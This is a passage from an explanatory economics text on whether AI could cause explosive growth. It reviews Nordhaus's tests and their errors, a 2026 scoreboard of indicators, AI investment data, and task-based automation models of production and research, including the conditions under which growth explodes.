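His estimate for free internet services also has an arithmetic error. He assumed that 245 million adults spend 1.5 hours a day online, a third of it for personal purposes, and that each personal hour is worth $9 more than what it replaced. These assumptions give about $400 billion a year, but he reports $135 billion, perhaps because he divided by three twice. The corrected figure is about 2 percent of GDP rather than 0.7 percent. Spread over the 20 years from 1995, it adds about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth.

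Together, the corrected estimates come to about 0.35 percentage points a year. Productivity was growing by only about 1 percent a year, so Nordhaus was wrong that mismeasurement hardly matters. But an error of this size could not hide a rise toward 20 percent growth. A constant error also could not hide an acceleration, because correcting it would raise growth by the same amount every year. The error would have to keep getting larger, and Nordhaus points out that earlier statistics also missed much of the value of plumbing, electricity and antibiotics.

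The 2017 revision adds a more direct test for hidden progress. If statisticians underestimated how fast computers were improving, industries that use computers would seem to produce more and more from the same inputs, so their measured total factor productivity would surge. From 1987 to 2014, productivity by this measure grew 7.6 percent a year in computers and electronics but only 2.7 percent in air transport, the next-fastest industry, and there was no general acceleration.

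### Gains that arrive late

Productivity could also fail to rise because businesses need time to learn how to use a new technology. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson make this argument in *The Productivity J-Curve*, published in the same journal issue as Nordhaus's article. They say that firms first have to retrain workers and reorganize production, and that the statistics include the cost of this effort but not most of what it creates.

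For example, suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units, and it assigns five of them to redesign its operations around AI. Output falls to 95 while the workforce is unchanged, so measured productivity drops by 5 percent even though the firm is building something valuable. Once the new system works, output might rise to 115. Measured productivity then grows by 21 percent, which overstates the improvement because part of that growth is a return on the earlier, unrecorded investment.

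Nordhaus discussed a version of this objection in 2017. He accepted that steam and electricity took decades to spread, but replied that they multiplied human work, whereas a singularity would replace human intelligence. This difference explains why AI might eventually have larger effects than steam, but not why those effects would appear in productivity statistics any sooner.

The objection weakens the productivity test in particular. If it is right, we should expect flat productivity in the early years of an AI boom, and investment and the composition of the capital stock should change before productivity does. But we should also expect flat productivity if AI disappoints, so the test cannot distinguish between the two cases until the gains are due.

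### Straight lines and curves

The date of 2100 comes from drawing a straight line through a process that, in the model, speeds up. The simulated economy from the previous section shows how much this matters. Its output growth passes 20 percent around year 52. The table compares Nordhaus's figures for the United States since 2000 with that economy in year 12, when its capital share was similar, in year 32, 20 years before growth reaches 20 percent, and in year 52.

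| | United States since 2000 | Year 12 | Year 32 | Year 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | About 39% | 40% | 56% | 75% |
| Annual rise in that share, in points | 0.47 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Wage growth | 1.1% | 4% | 8% | 16% |
| Annual fall in the price of capital relative to wages | 0.5% | 14% | 18% | 26% |
| Annual growth in effective capital per unit of output | −0.2% | 8% | 8% | 7% |

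For capital's share, the straight line is a fairly good approximation. A straight-line projection made in year 12 would have the share reaching 80 percent about 62 years later, while the simulated economy takes about 46 years. If the American share followed the same curve at its own slower pace, it would reach 80 percent in the late 2070s rather than in 2100.

Projecting growth itself would be much less accurate. Output in the simulated economy grows by just over 5 percent in year 12, and a straight line from there reaches 20 percent growth after more than 90 years, while the simulated economy reaches it after about 40.

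Twenty years before takeoff in this model, output is growing by 10 percent a year and wages by 8 percent, and more than half of all income goes to capital. In an economy that followed the model, the approach of takeoff would therefore be obvious well in advance, provided σ did not suddenly rise.

The comparison also suggests a better argument for Nordhaus's conclusion than his projection. American capital income was rising at close to the simulated rate, but nothing else in the table resembled the simulation. If computers had been replacing workers as the model describes, capital goods should have become much cheaper relative to wages, and wages should have grown much faster. Capital's share was probably rising for other reasons, in which case extending its trend is a poor way to estimate when a singularity might happen.

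This comparison is somewhat biased against the model, because the simulation assumes that all capital improves by 10 percent a year from the beginning. In the real economy, computers and software are a small part of the capital stock, so the early signals would be weaker.

### Explosions the tests could miss

Hanson makes a broader objection in *Failed Singularity Model*. He agrees that the data are inconsistent with Nordhaus's model but notes that many other models are possible. A different kind of explosion might show up differently in the data.

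In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), for example, production generates data that make machines more productive. Investment alone can produce only finite growth, and so can data alone, even if a fixed stock of machines keeps learning. But when both accumulate, each raises the return to the other, and the result is a Type II explosion.

The model does not require capital and labor to be gross substitutes. They can remain complements at any given moment, while machines' growing productivity at individual tasks eventually has the larger effect. An economist who estimated σ before the takeoff could find a value below 1 and wrongly conclude, on Nordhaus's criteria, that growth would stagnate.

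### The scoreboard in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks twelve indicators, three of which come from Nordhaus's list: productivity growth, capital's share of income, and information technology's share of capital. It leaves out σ because timely estimates are hard to produce and interpret. It also leaves out unmeasured productivity because regular data are lacking, though it plans to add a measure. New indicators include electricity generation and capital's share of income along an industry's whole supply chain.

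The ratings from July 1, 2026 were as follows.

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; total factor productivity growth; labor productivity growth; energy consumption; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |
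| Contradictory evidence | None |

The productivity ratings are the most direct update of Nordhaus's main test. By mid-2026, neither total factor productivity nor output per hour had departed from its recent growth rate. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds no decisive evidence of a transformation. On an earlier version of its site, the *Takeoff Tracker*, Philip Trammell, who works on the project, wrote that there was "still little evidence for a rapid wave of automation" in the macroeconomic data. Only the rating for real interest rates differs between the two versions; it moved from neutral to mild.

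To rate the evidence from each indicator, the Lab's economists estimate its trend and usual fluctuations, typically from 1997 to 2019. They then assume that the trend stopped in 2010 and simulate how far the indicator would drift from its 2010 level by chance. They call the evidence strong if the latest yearly average is higher than 95 percent of the simulated values, and mild if it is higher than between 80 and 95 percent of them.

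An indicator can therefore be rated strong just by continuing to rise as it did before 2010. According to the Lab's notes, both of the strong indicators have done this. These continued trends are consistent with Nordhaus's model, but they are not an acceleration.

If the twelve indicators were independent, we would expect about two or three to be rated mild or strong by chance. Six are, and none is rated contradictory. But the six are not independent, since three of them measure the importance of computers and software in the capital stock. The tests that passed in 2015 still pass, and the productivity test still fails.

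### The surge in AI investment

Investment has changed the most since Nordhaus wrote. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The total was flat in 2022 and 2023, then rose by 51 percent in 2024 and 69 percent in 2025.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
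|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, billions of dollars | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Relative to US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Relative to US private fixed investment | 3.3% | 4.3% | 7.1% | 13.7% | 19.2% |

For comparison, telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP in the late 1990s. These percentages somewhat overstate AI's importance in the American economy, because they compare the companies' worldwide spending with American totals and include spending on things like warehouses. But they leave out smaller data-center companies, which spent about $38 billion in 2025. The 2027 figures are the authors' estimates, as no company had issued formal guidance for that year.

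Spending on this scale affects GDP before AI makes anyone more productive, because building a data center counts as output. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2 percent GDP growth in the year to the end of 2025. Without it, business investment in equipment would have been negative.

The effect on Nordhaus's test of the capital stock will be smaller than these numbers imply, because computers lose value quickly. Suppose AI equipment loses 20 percent of its value each year and other capital loses 5 percent. If AI equipment accounted for 13.7 percent of investment every year, it would eventually make up only about 4 percent of the capital stock. To reach 80 percent, it would have to account for 94 percent of investment. An economy could thus spend a large part of its income on AI while this test still put the singularity far in the future.

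Wachter and Wachter use the investment data to infer what companies expect. Profit-maximizing firms would not spend this much unless they thought the equipment would pay for itself. In their model, the planned spending makes sense if productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor of about 2.7, which would add about 5 percentage points to total GDP growth by 2030. Further jumps of the same size could raise that addition to as much as 58 points.

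Unlike Nordhaus's tests, this evidence measures expectations rather than results. It is available early, when productivity might still be flat for the reasons that Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson give. But relying on it means assuming that the companies are right about their future profits, and they could be wrong. Some may also be spending mainly to avoid falling behind their competitors, in which case the total is weaker evidence of what they expect AI to do for the economy.

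## Automating production task by task, and why the last tasks hold growth back

Nordhaus treated all human work as a single input that capital replaces more or less easily. Task-based models instead split production into many tasks, and automation means machines take over one more of them. Aghion and colleagues chose this approach because it lets them treat AI as the latest stage of a process that began with the spinning jenny, and so use two centuries of experience with automation to constrain the model.

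### Zeira's model and the Kaldor facts

The economist David Champernowne wrote the first model of task-by-task automation in 1961. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, made it part of growth theory, though he mainly wanted to explain why some countries are so much richer than others. In his model, machines save labor but need more capital, so they are profitable only in countries with high productivity. Those countries adopt the machines, which widens the gap between them and the rest.

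Aghion and colleagues use a simplified version in which output is the product of several tasks, each raised to a power, and the powers add up to 1. One worker produces one unit of a task, and after automation one unit of capital can do the same. Suppose there are three tasks with equal weight. If machines can do one of them, output is proportional to A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), the standard Cobb-Douglas function. If they can do two, it is proportional to A × K^(2/3) × L^(1/3). The exponent on capital is the share of tasks that machines do.

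If A grows by 1.3 percent a year, long-run growth in output per worker equals 1.3 percent divided by labor's share of income. That is about 2 percent a year when machines do a third of the tasks, 2.6 percent when they do half and 3.9 percent when they do two thirds. Capital's share of income rises from 33 to 50 to 67 percent. Two centuries of automation should therefore have raised both growth and capital's share, which contradicts the Kaldor facts.

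If a model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) to 1, people spend a fixed share of their income on each task, however cheap it gets. When machines take over weaving in such a model, the entire share of income that weavers used to earn goes to the owners of the looms, even after cloth costs almost nothing.

In *Automation and Unemployment*, Nakamura and Zeira (2018) acknowledge two shortcomings of Zeira's 1998 model: labor's share falls to zero in the long run, and total factor productivity does not grow. The simplified version avoids the second only by assuming that A grows.

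### New tasks for people

In *The Race Between Machine and Man* (2016), Acemoglu and Restrepo offer one solution, in which the economy creates new tasks for people as it automates old ones. Suppose machines do 40 of an economy's 100 tasks. Over a decade, they take over 10 more, while 10 of the tasks they already did become obsolete and 10 new ones appear that only people can do. Machines still do 40 of the 100 tasks, so growth and capital's share can stay constant.

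In their model, the balance between automating tasks and inventing new ones can correct itself. Automation makes it cheaper to produce with labor, which reduces the reward for automating further and raises the reward for inventing new tasks. But if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, machines end up doing every task.

Nakamura and Zeira also add new tasks, but in their model the old ones never disappear. Firms then adopt a new task only if the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is above 1. Otherwise every task is essential, and a new one would only add another possible bottleneck. The model has no takeoff because they assume that each further task needs more capital to automate than the last.

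Trammell and Korinek accept that new work, such as web development, has offset some of the effects of automation. They warn that people who extrapolate from today's list of tasks may underestimate how far away full automation is. But they also see a limit to task creation, because people have a finite set of abilities and machines that match all of them can do both old and new tasks.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, make the same point by breaking jobs into much smaller pieces. The seemingly new task of prompt engineering consists of deciding what one wants, writing a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again. People did all of this long before generative AI existed.

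### The model of Aghion, Jones and Jones

Aghion and colleagues keep the set of tasks fixed but lower the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, to below 1, so Baumol's cost disease applies.

There is a continuum of tasks, numbered from 0 to 1. If X is the amount produced of each task, output is the average of X^ρ over all tasks, raised to the power 1/ρ, with ρ below zero. To keep the formulas short, A equals 1 here. Capital does a share b of the tasks and labor does the rest. All tasks enter in the same way, so it is best to spread capital evenly over the automated tasks and labor evenly over the others. Each automated task gets K/b units of capital, and each remaining task gets L/(1−b) units of labor. Output is therefore

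Y = [b × (K/b)^ρ + (1−b) × (L/(1−b))^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Collecting the terms in b gives

Y = [b^(1−ρ) × K^ρ + (1−b)^(1−ρ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

For example, if ρ is −1 (so σ is 0.5) and L is 1, this becomes Y = 1/[b²/K + (1−b)²]. The table shows output and capital's share of income for different values of b and K.

| Automated share (b) | Output, K = 10 | Capital share, K = 10 | Output, K = 100 | Capital share, K = 100 | Output with unlimited capital |
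|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 9% | 3.96 | 1% | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8.4 | 47% | 14.7 | 8% | 16 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 89% | 55 | 45% | 100 |

When machines do half the tasks, ten times as much capital raises output by only 9 percent, and no amount of capital can raise output above 4. That limit rises to 100 when machines do 90 percent of the tasks.

With ρ at −1, output works like the average speed of a trip. If a car covers half the distance in no time, its average speed only doubles, because the other half takes as long as before. In the economy, automating half the tasks also frees workers to put twice as much labor into each remaining task. The two doublings together raise output from 1 to 4. When a share b of tasks is automated, the ceiling on output is 1/(1−b)², so it quadruples each time the number of remaining tasks halves.

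As capital accumulates, its share of income falls because machines' products become so cheap that people spend little on them. With unlimited capital, that share falls to zero, and workers receive all the income even if they do only a tenth of the tasks. Automation raises capital's share by increasing the number of tasks for which capital is paid. In this model, capital's share therefore depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to capital accumulation.

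### Why automation acts like better workers

Automation makes capital less productive in this model, a result Aghion and colleagues call surprising. With ρ at −1, the formula is the same as for an economy with K/b² units of effective capital and L/(1−b)² units of effective labor. If K is 10 and L is 1, raising b from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces effective capital from 40 to about 12 and increases effective labor from 4 to 100.

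The same ten units of capital now cover more tasks, which leaves 11 units per task instead of 20. Labor is concentrated on a fifth as many tasks, so each of those tasks gets five times as much labor. Output rises because labor was the bottleneck. When σ is above 1, the effects reverse and automation makes capital more productive.

Growth theorists have known since Hirofumi Uzawa's work in 1961 that, to keep both growth and factor shares constant, technology has to act as if it made workers more productive. In *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, Trammell (2023) calls this absurd if taken literally, because workers would move faster and faster beside machines that never change. He considers the task model a "brilliant insight" because it produces the same mathematics from a realistic process in which machines take over more and more of the work.

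Automation raises output only if each automated task gets more capital than each remaining task gets labor, or K/b > L/(1−b). Otherwise capital is the scarce input, and spreading it over more tasks does not raise output.

### One third of income for almost all of the tasks

Aghion and colleagues ran three simulations with different paths for automation. In the first, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, and there is no other technological progress. The economy starts with no automation and approaches full automation but never reaches it. Growth is steady in the long run, and capital's share rises from zero to about one third and stays there.

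When ρ is −1, long-run growth is twice the fraction of remaining tasks automated each year, so automating 1 percent of them a year gives 2 percent growth. The next table shows such a path for an economy whose capital stays worth three years of output.

| Year | Tasks automated | Labor per remaining task | Output | Capital's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 69 | 50% | 2 | 3.7 | 8% |
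| 139 | 75% | 4 | 13 | 19% |
| 230 | 90% | 10 | 73 | 27% |
| 461 | 99% | 100 | 6,700 | 33% |

By year 461, people do 1 percent of the tasks but earn two thirds of all income, because the tasks they still do are essential and everything else has become cheap.

The limit of one third depends on how much capital the economy accumulates. With ρ at −1, capital's share is b² × Y/K. Suppose households save 21 percent of output, output grows by 2 percent a year and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Investment must then equal 7 percent of the capital stock for capital to grow as fast as output, so capital settles at 0.21/0.07 = 3 times annual output. As b approaches 1, capital's share approaches 0.07/0.21, or one third. More saving lowers this limit, to one quarter if households save 28 percent. For other values of ρ, the limit is (saving rate/(growth + depreciation))^ρ.

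Capital's share cannot show how far automation has progressed, because the answer depends on how much a unit of capital does compared with a unit of labor. If they do the same amount, this arithmetic seems to imply that machines already do nearly everything, since capital's share today is about a third. If a unit of capital does only a quarter as much, the same share would fit an economy in which machines do half the tasks. In slides on the paper, Aghion and colleagues ask what fraction of tasks is automated today but leave the question open.

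Whole sectors can also shrink in the model. In the long run of this simulation, they lose share of spending when machines take over their tasks. In year 230, 1 percent of all tasks accounts for about 7.3 percent of spending if people do them, but only 0.3 percent if machines do. After the takeover, capital in each automated task grows only about as fast as output, so the task's share of spending stops falling. This differs from the account by Aghion and colleagues, who write that sectors like agriculture keep losing share after automation because their prices keep falling. A sector in the simulation can still shrink gradually if machines take over its tasks one at a time.

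### Better machines as well as more automation

The first simulation assumes that machines never improve, which Aghion and colleagues consider too extreme. Farmers went from plows to tractors to combine harvesters, and each new machine did much the same task better. If A grows as well, capital's share no longer settles at a third. With ρ at −1, doubling A halves capital's share for a given ratio of capital to output.

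The two kinds of progress could offset each other. If b rises from 0.5 to 0.6, effective capital falls by almost a third, and machines have to become 44 percent more productive to make up for it. If they improve at exactly that rate, only effective labor grows, and growth is balanced. Aghion and colleagues thought this seemed an unlikely coincidence but suggested that later work might justify it. In *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, Jones and Liu (2024) developed the idea into a full model. In it, the interplay between automation and better machines, which they called a "tug of war" in an earlier draft (Jones and Liu, 2022), can produce balanced growth.

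In the second simulation, A grows by 2 percent a year and automation proceeds at exactly the rate that keeps capital's share constant. With ρ at −1, the growth rate of b must equal (1−b)/2 times the growth rate of capital per worker. If machines do half the tasks and capital per worker grows by 4 percent a year, b must grow by 1 percent a year. Aghion and colleagues call this a knife-edge condition because any other rate would change capital's share.

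Capital's share stays constant in this simulation, but growth accelerates. Output grows at the growth rate of A plus b times the growth rate of capital, where b is the fraction of tasks machines do. If capital grew as fast as output, growth would be 2.5 percent when machines do a fifth of the tasks and 4 percent when they do half. Aghion and colleagues stop automation in year 150. Capital's share must then fall because capital keeps accumulating, and growth heads back toward 2 percent.

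The third simulation alternates between 30 years of automation and 30 years without it, while A grows by 0.4 percent a year throughout. In year 100, after a burst of automation has ended, capital's share is relatively high and growth is relatively low. Aghion and colleagues see at least a superficial resemblance to recent American experience. But they say other parameter values can produce a wide range of outcomes, so the resemblance is weak evidence for the model.

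Trammell calls the third simulation "rather ad hoc", since fluctuations in automation unsurprisingly cause fluctuations in growth. He also thinks the simulation obscures one of the model's strengths. Piketty documented that capital's share and the ratio of capital to output have risen together. In a standard production function, that implies σ above 1, although most other evidence puts σ below 1. In the task model, capital's share can rise with σ below 1 because machines take over more tasks.

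In the first simulation, capital's share rises for centuries before leveling off at a third, while growth stays near 2 percent. A rising capital share is therefore consistent with both an approaching takeoff and a permanent bottleneck, which weakens Nordhaus's test based on that share.

### When machines can do everything

Automating 99 percent of tasks raises the ceiling on output to 10,000, and automating 99.9 percent raises it to 1 million, but the ceiling disappears only when all tasks are automated (b = 1). Output then equals the capital stock, so an economy that saves 21 percent of output and loses 5 percent of its capital each year grows by 16 percent a year without further technological progress. If machines also keep improving, growth accelerates as in Nordhaus's model.

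Whether b can reach 1 depends on how hard the hardest tasks are. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the amount of computation a machine needs to do them. In their model, the maximum complexity machines can handle grows exponentially. If human tasks have no upper bound on complexity, and the number of tasks falls off slowly enough at high complexity, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, as in the first simulation. If there is an upper bound, machines can do every task by some finite date. Korinek and Suh motivate the second case by noting that the human brain has finite computing capacity.

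The first case requires a very large supply of hard tasks. Suppose the complexity that machines can handle doubles every two years, in line with Moore's law. For automation to proceed at 1 percent a year, each doubling must let machines take over only about 2 percent of the remaining tasks. According to Korinek and Suh, the computation used to train leading AI systems has doubled about every six months. If the complexity that machines can handle grew that fast, that share would have to be only about 0.5 percent.

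Society could also choose not to automate every task. Korinek and Suh consider jobs, such as priest and judge, that people might reserve for humans even after machines could do them. With enough of these jobs, labor stays scarce and wages can keep rising.

### When automation outruns capital

The bottleneck can also end before machines can do every task. In the worked example with K = 10 and L = 1, output reaches 11 when machines do 91 percent of the tasks. Beyond that point there is less capital per automated task than labor per remaining task, so some workers go back to tasks that machines could do, and further automation does not raise output. One more worker then adds as much to output as one more machine.

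Korinek and Suh call capital and labor perfect substitutes at the margin in this situation. They find that with a fixed capital stock, wages rise and then fall as automation advances. In the example, the wage rises from 1 with no automation to about 4.7 when machines do 70 percent of the tasks, then falls back to 1 at 91 percent. Capital accumulation can reverse the decline. If machines do 90 percent of the tasks, the wage is about 1.2 with 10 units of capital but about 30 with 100 units. In one of their scenarios, AI quickly automates a large group of tasks and leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse, then recover once enough capital has accumulated to make labor scarce again.

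Even if automation is steady, as in the first simulation, capital's share approaches 100 percent when the rate of automation is high enough relative to the rate of investment. Aghion and colleagues credit this result to the economist Pascual Restrepo. The table gives long-run outcomes with ρ at −1, a saving rate of 21 percent and depreciation of 5 percent.

| Fraction of remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run growth | Capital's long-run share |
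|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 33% |
| 2% | 4% | 43% |
| 4% | 8% | 62% |
| 8% | 16% | 100% |

At 8 percent a year and above, capital accumulates too slowly to keep up with effective labor, so capital becomes the limiting input and growth stays at 16 percent. That is the same rate as under full automation, even though people always do some of the tasks.

The first three rows matter more for the debate about AI. Growth can rise above 2 percent despite bottlenecks. If AI raised the pace of automation from 1 to 4 percent of the remaining tasks a year, growth would eventually quadruple, even with σ at 0.5 and people still earning more than a third of income. The first simulation matches the Kaldor facts only because automation never speeds up.

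### When tasks are easy to replace

If σ between tasks is above 1, an economy can do without the tasks that machines cannot do. With ρ at 0.5 (σ at 2), an economy in which machines do half the tasks produces about 8.7 with 10 units of capital and about 530 with 1,000 units. With σ at 0.5, the same increase in capital raises output only from 3.6 to just under 4. Capital's share rises from 76 to 97 percent when σ is 2 and falls from 9 to 0.1 percent when σ is 0.5. When σ is above 1, capital accumulation alone can therefore drive growth in the way Nordhaus described, even if the last tasks are never automated. The bottleneck result depends on σ staying below 1 as the economy changes.

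### The assumed path of automation

In all three simulations, Aghion and colleagues choose the path of b and work out the consequences, so the simulations don't explain why automation proceeds at the rate it does. They considered letting research determine the path, but whether automation would then outpace capital accumulation depends on details of the research process. They write that "we do not have adequate knowledge on how to make these assumptions". The model can show that nearly complete automation is compatible with steady growth and a stable labor share, but it can't predict whether AI will automate tasks at the required pace.

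The economist Seth Benzell, who evaluated the paper alongside Trammell, thinks Aghion and colleagues were right not to go further on this point, but he objects to the fixed saving rate. In his work with coauthors, young workers save from their wages and retired people spend. Automation that shifts income from workers to owners of capital can then reduce saving enough to leave later generations poorer. In their published reply, Aghion and colleagues agreed with all the evaluators' points.

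The saving rate also affects the limits calculated above. If it fell from 21 to 14 percent while output kept growing by 2 percent a year, capital's long-run share would rise from a third to a half. The fastest growth that capital accumulation could sustain would fall from 16 to 9 percent a year, so automation would outpace accumulation sooner.

Later work has tried to explain the pace of automation within the model. Jones and Tonetti do this for both production and research. They find that growth accelerates, but very slowly, because weak links, the tasks with the lowest productivity, limit total output.

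## Automating research, and the conditions for runaway growth

The models so far automate only the production of goods, while technology improves at a pace the modeler chooses. If machines also do research, better technology can make the economy richer, a richer economy can build more machines, and those machines can improve technology further. Whether this feedback leads to runaway growth depends on how strong it is compared with the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

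### Research as a set of tasks

Aghion and colleagues apply their task model to research, which also consists of many separate activities. Machines have already taken over some of these or made them easier, such as finding data, solving math problems and sequencing genomes. To isolate the effect, they assume that workers make goods without capital, so output is Y = A × L. Capital works only in research. Technology grows at the rate

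g = constant × A^(−β) × R,

where R is research input and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. This sets λ to 1, so twice as much research input brings twice as much progress.

R combines machines and researchers the way output combined capital and labor in the previous section. If σ between research tasks is 0.5, machines do a share b of the tasks, and machines are plentiful, R is the number of researchers divided by (1−b)².

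Suppose β is 2 and the whole population, including researchers, grows by 1 percent a year. Technology then grows by 0.5 percent a year in the long run. If machines suddenly take over half of all research tasks, R quadruples and growth jumps to 2 percent. But faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Growth falls to 0.8 percent after about 70 years and eventually returns to 0.5 percent, leaving technology twice as advanced as it would otherwise have been.

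A one-time rise in automation has a lasting effect on growth only under other assumptions. Growth stays higher if ideas do not get harder to find (β = 0), or if the elasticity of substitution between research tasks (σ) is 1. In the second case, this is because capital grows faster than the population and automation gives capital more weight in research. In the same example, an economy in which capital's exponent in research is one half grows by 0.67 percent a year instead of 0.5.

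If σ is above 1, research can continue without any researchers. Aghion and colleagues say that growth then explodes "under fairly general conditions", even if automation never advances. This is one reason they concentrate on complements. Trammell and Korinek say more precisely that, as long as production still depends on labor, growth explodes only if β is smaller than λ.

If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks every year, rather than many tasks in a single jump, the same researchers concentrate on ever fewer tasks, which has the same effect as hiring more of them. In the example, automating 0.25 percent of the remaining tasks a year adds 0.5 percentage points to the growth of R and raises growth in technology from 0.5 to 0.75 percent. Aghion and colleagues conclude that ongoing automation might replace population growth as the source of economic growth.

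That conclusion requires capital to grow faster than effective research labor, because machines have to do all the tasks that people no longer do. Aghion and colleagues say this holds for many parameter values and give β below 1 as an example. When β is above 1, the requirement limits growth. Capital in the example grows 1 percentage point faster than technology, and research input cannot outgrow capital forever, so technology growth can never settle above 1 percent a year, however fast automation proceeds. If the population is constant, automated research cannot sustain any constant growth rate. Since most estimates put β well above λ, the case with β above 1 is probably more relevant.

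Trammell also objects that the pace of research automation comes from outside the model. New technology presumably makes further automation possible, and for some parameter values that feedback alone causes a growth explosion.

### Automating all of production, or all of research

Aghion and colleagues give four examples of how growth could explode. The first is the fully automated economy of the previous section, in which output is A × K. If the saving rate and depreciation are the same as in that section, and A starts at 1 and grows by 1.3 percent a year, output grows by about 17 percent a year at first and about 38 percent a year after 53 years, when A has doubled. This is a Type I explosion, like the one in Nordhaus's model.

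Trammell points out that the example does not need its assumption of steady technological progress. If the number of human researchers is constant and ideas get harder to find, A rises more and more slowly but without limit, so the growth rate of output also has no upper limit. If β is 2, the doubling of A takes 115 years instead of 53.

In the second example, machines do all the research while people still make all the goods. With a constant workforce, capital is roughly proportional to technology, so g is proportional to A^(1−β). If β is one half, each doubling of technology also doubles the number of machines doing research, but each further percent of progress then requires 41 percent more research. Growth therefore rises by 41 percent with each doubling, so the doubling times shrink by a constant proportion, which makes this a Type II explosion.

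If β is 1, the two effects cancel and the growth rate is constant. If β is 2, the growth rate halves each time technology doubles, so technology improves by the same absolute amount every year. Depending on β, automating research alone can therefore have a more extreme or a much weaker effect than automating production alone.

The more extreme result is possible because ideas, unlike machines, are nonrival.

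### The date of an explosion

The feedback determines when output becomes infinite. Suppose technology starts at A = 1 and grows at the rate g0 × A^m, where g0 is initial growth and m is the strength of the feedback. In the second example, m is 1 − β. Solving this equation gives

A = (1 − g0 × m × t)^(−1/m),

which becomes infinite after 1/(g0 × m) years. With initial growth of 2 percent and m at 0.5, that is 1/(0.02 × 0.5) = 100 years. With m at 0.1, it is 500 years.

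| Feedback (m) | Years until infinite output, from 2% growth | Years until growth passes 20% | Improvement in technology by then | Years until infinite output, from 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 45 | 10-fold | 10 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 90 | 100-fold | 20 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 450 | 10 billion-fold | 100 |

Most of the acceleration comes late. With m at 0.5, growth takes 50 years to rise from 2 to 4 percent and another 40 to reach Nordhaus's threshold of 20 percent. Ten years after that, the growth rate becomes infinite.

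Any m above zero produces a Type II explosion in the mathematics, but a weak feedback is little guide to the real world. With m at 0.1, the equation would have to hold while technology improved ten billion-fold for growth to reach 20 percent, and something else would very likely change first. The time to the explosion depends as much on initial growth as on m, so a one-time gain from AI that raised growth from 2 to 10 percent would cut that time by a factor of five.

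These dates are somewhat too early for the second example, because they assume that capital keeps up with technology. Saving takes time, so capital falls behind as growth accelerates. Aghion and colleagues therefore prove the explosion with an exponent half as large. When β is one half, m gradually falls from 0.5 toward 0.25, which puts the date between 100 and 200 years away.

### Explosions with people still at work

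The third example does not require full automation of anything. It uses Cobb-Douglas functions for both production and research, so σ between tasks is 1. With constant numbers of workers and researchers,

Y is proportional to A × K^α, and g is proportional to A^(−β) × K^ξ.

Following Zeira, Aghion and colleagues interpret α and ξ as the shares of tasks that machines do in production and in research.

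Trammell and Korinek derive the condition for an explosion in two steps. If capital stays proportional to output, then K is proportional to A × K^α, which means that K is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Putting this into the research equation gives

g proportional to A^(ξ/(1−α) − β).

Growth explodes if the exponent is positive, or

ξ/(1 − α) > β.

The left side measures how much research input rises when technology improves. A 1 percent improvement eventually raises capital by 1/(1−α) percent, because extra output leads to extra investment, which raises output again. Research input then rises by ξ/(1−α) percent. If this increase exceeds the rise in difficulty, each improvement brings the next one sooner. If the two sides are equal, growth is exponential. If the left side is smaller, growth slows unless the population grows.

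When α, ξ and β are all one half, the left side is 1, so growth explodes even though people do half the tasks in both sectors. The next table gives the value that ξ must exceed for other combinations.

| Capital's exponent in production (α) | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

With λ at 1, ξ cannot exceed 1. When β is 3, even fully automating research is therefore not enough at today's capital share. Capital's exponent in production must also exceed two thirds. As the exponent rises above that level, the research requirement falls quickly.

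As α approaches 1, the left side of the condition becomes infinite. So if machines do all the work in production and at least some of it in research, growth explodes however fast ideas get harder to find. Capital can then multiply even if technology does not improve, and the resulting exponential growth in research input eventually outweighs any fixed β. Trammell thinks this "could have been the paper's headline result", but Aghion and colleagues never quite state it.

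The third example's weakness is that it assumes σ is 1. Aghion and colleagues had abandoned that assumption for production because it implied that automation should have raised growth and capital's share for two centuries. With σ below 1, the remaining human tasks eventually hold growth back, and Aghion and colleagues say an explosion then requires machines to do every task. For this reason, Trammell and Korinek call Cobb-Douglas, the case where σ is 1, an "edge case".

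### The mistake in the published proof

The published proof of the third result contains an error. The proof is meant to show that the growth rate of technology is always larger than some positive power of A, which would be enough for a Type II explosion. It multiplies the growth rates of technology and capital and replaces each term with a smaller one. The last step combines the remaining powers of A incorrectly, giving the wrong exponent.

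The problem appears in Aghion and colleagues' own example, which sets α, ξ and β to one half. The terms then combine to A^(−0.5), but the chapter has A to the power of 1. A negative exponent shows only that growth is larger than something that shrinks toward zero, which doesn't prove that growth explodes.

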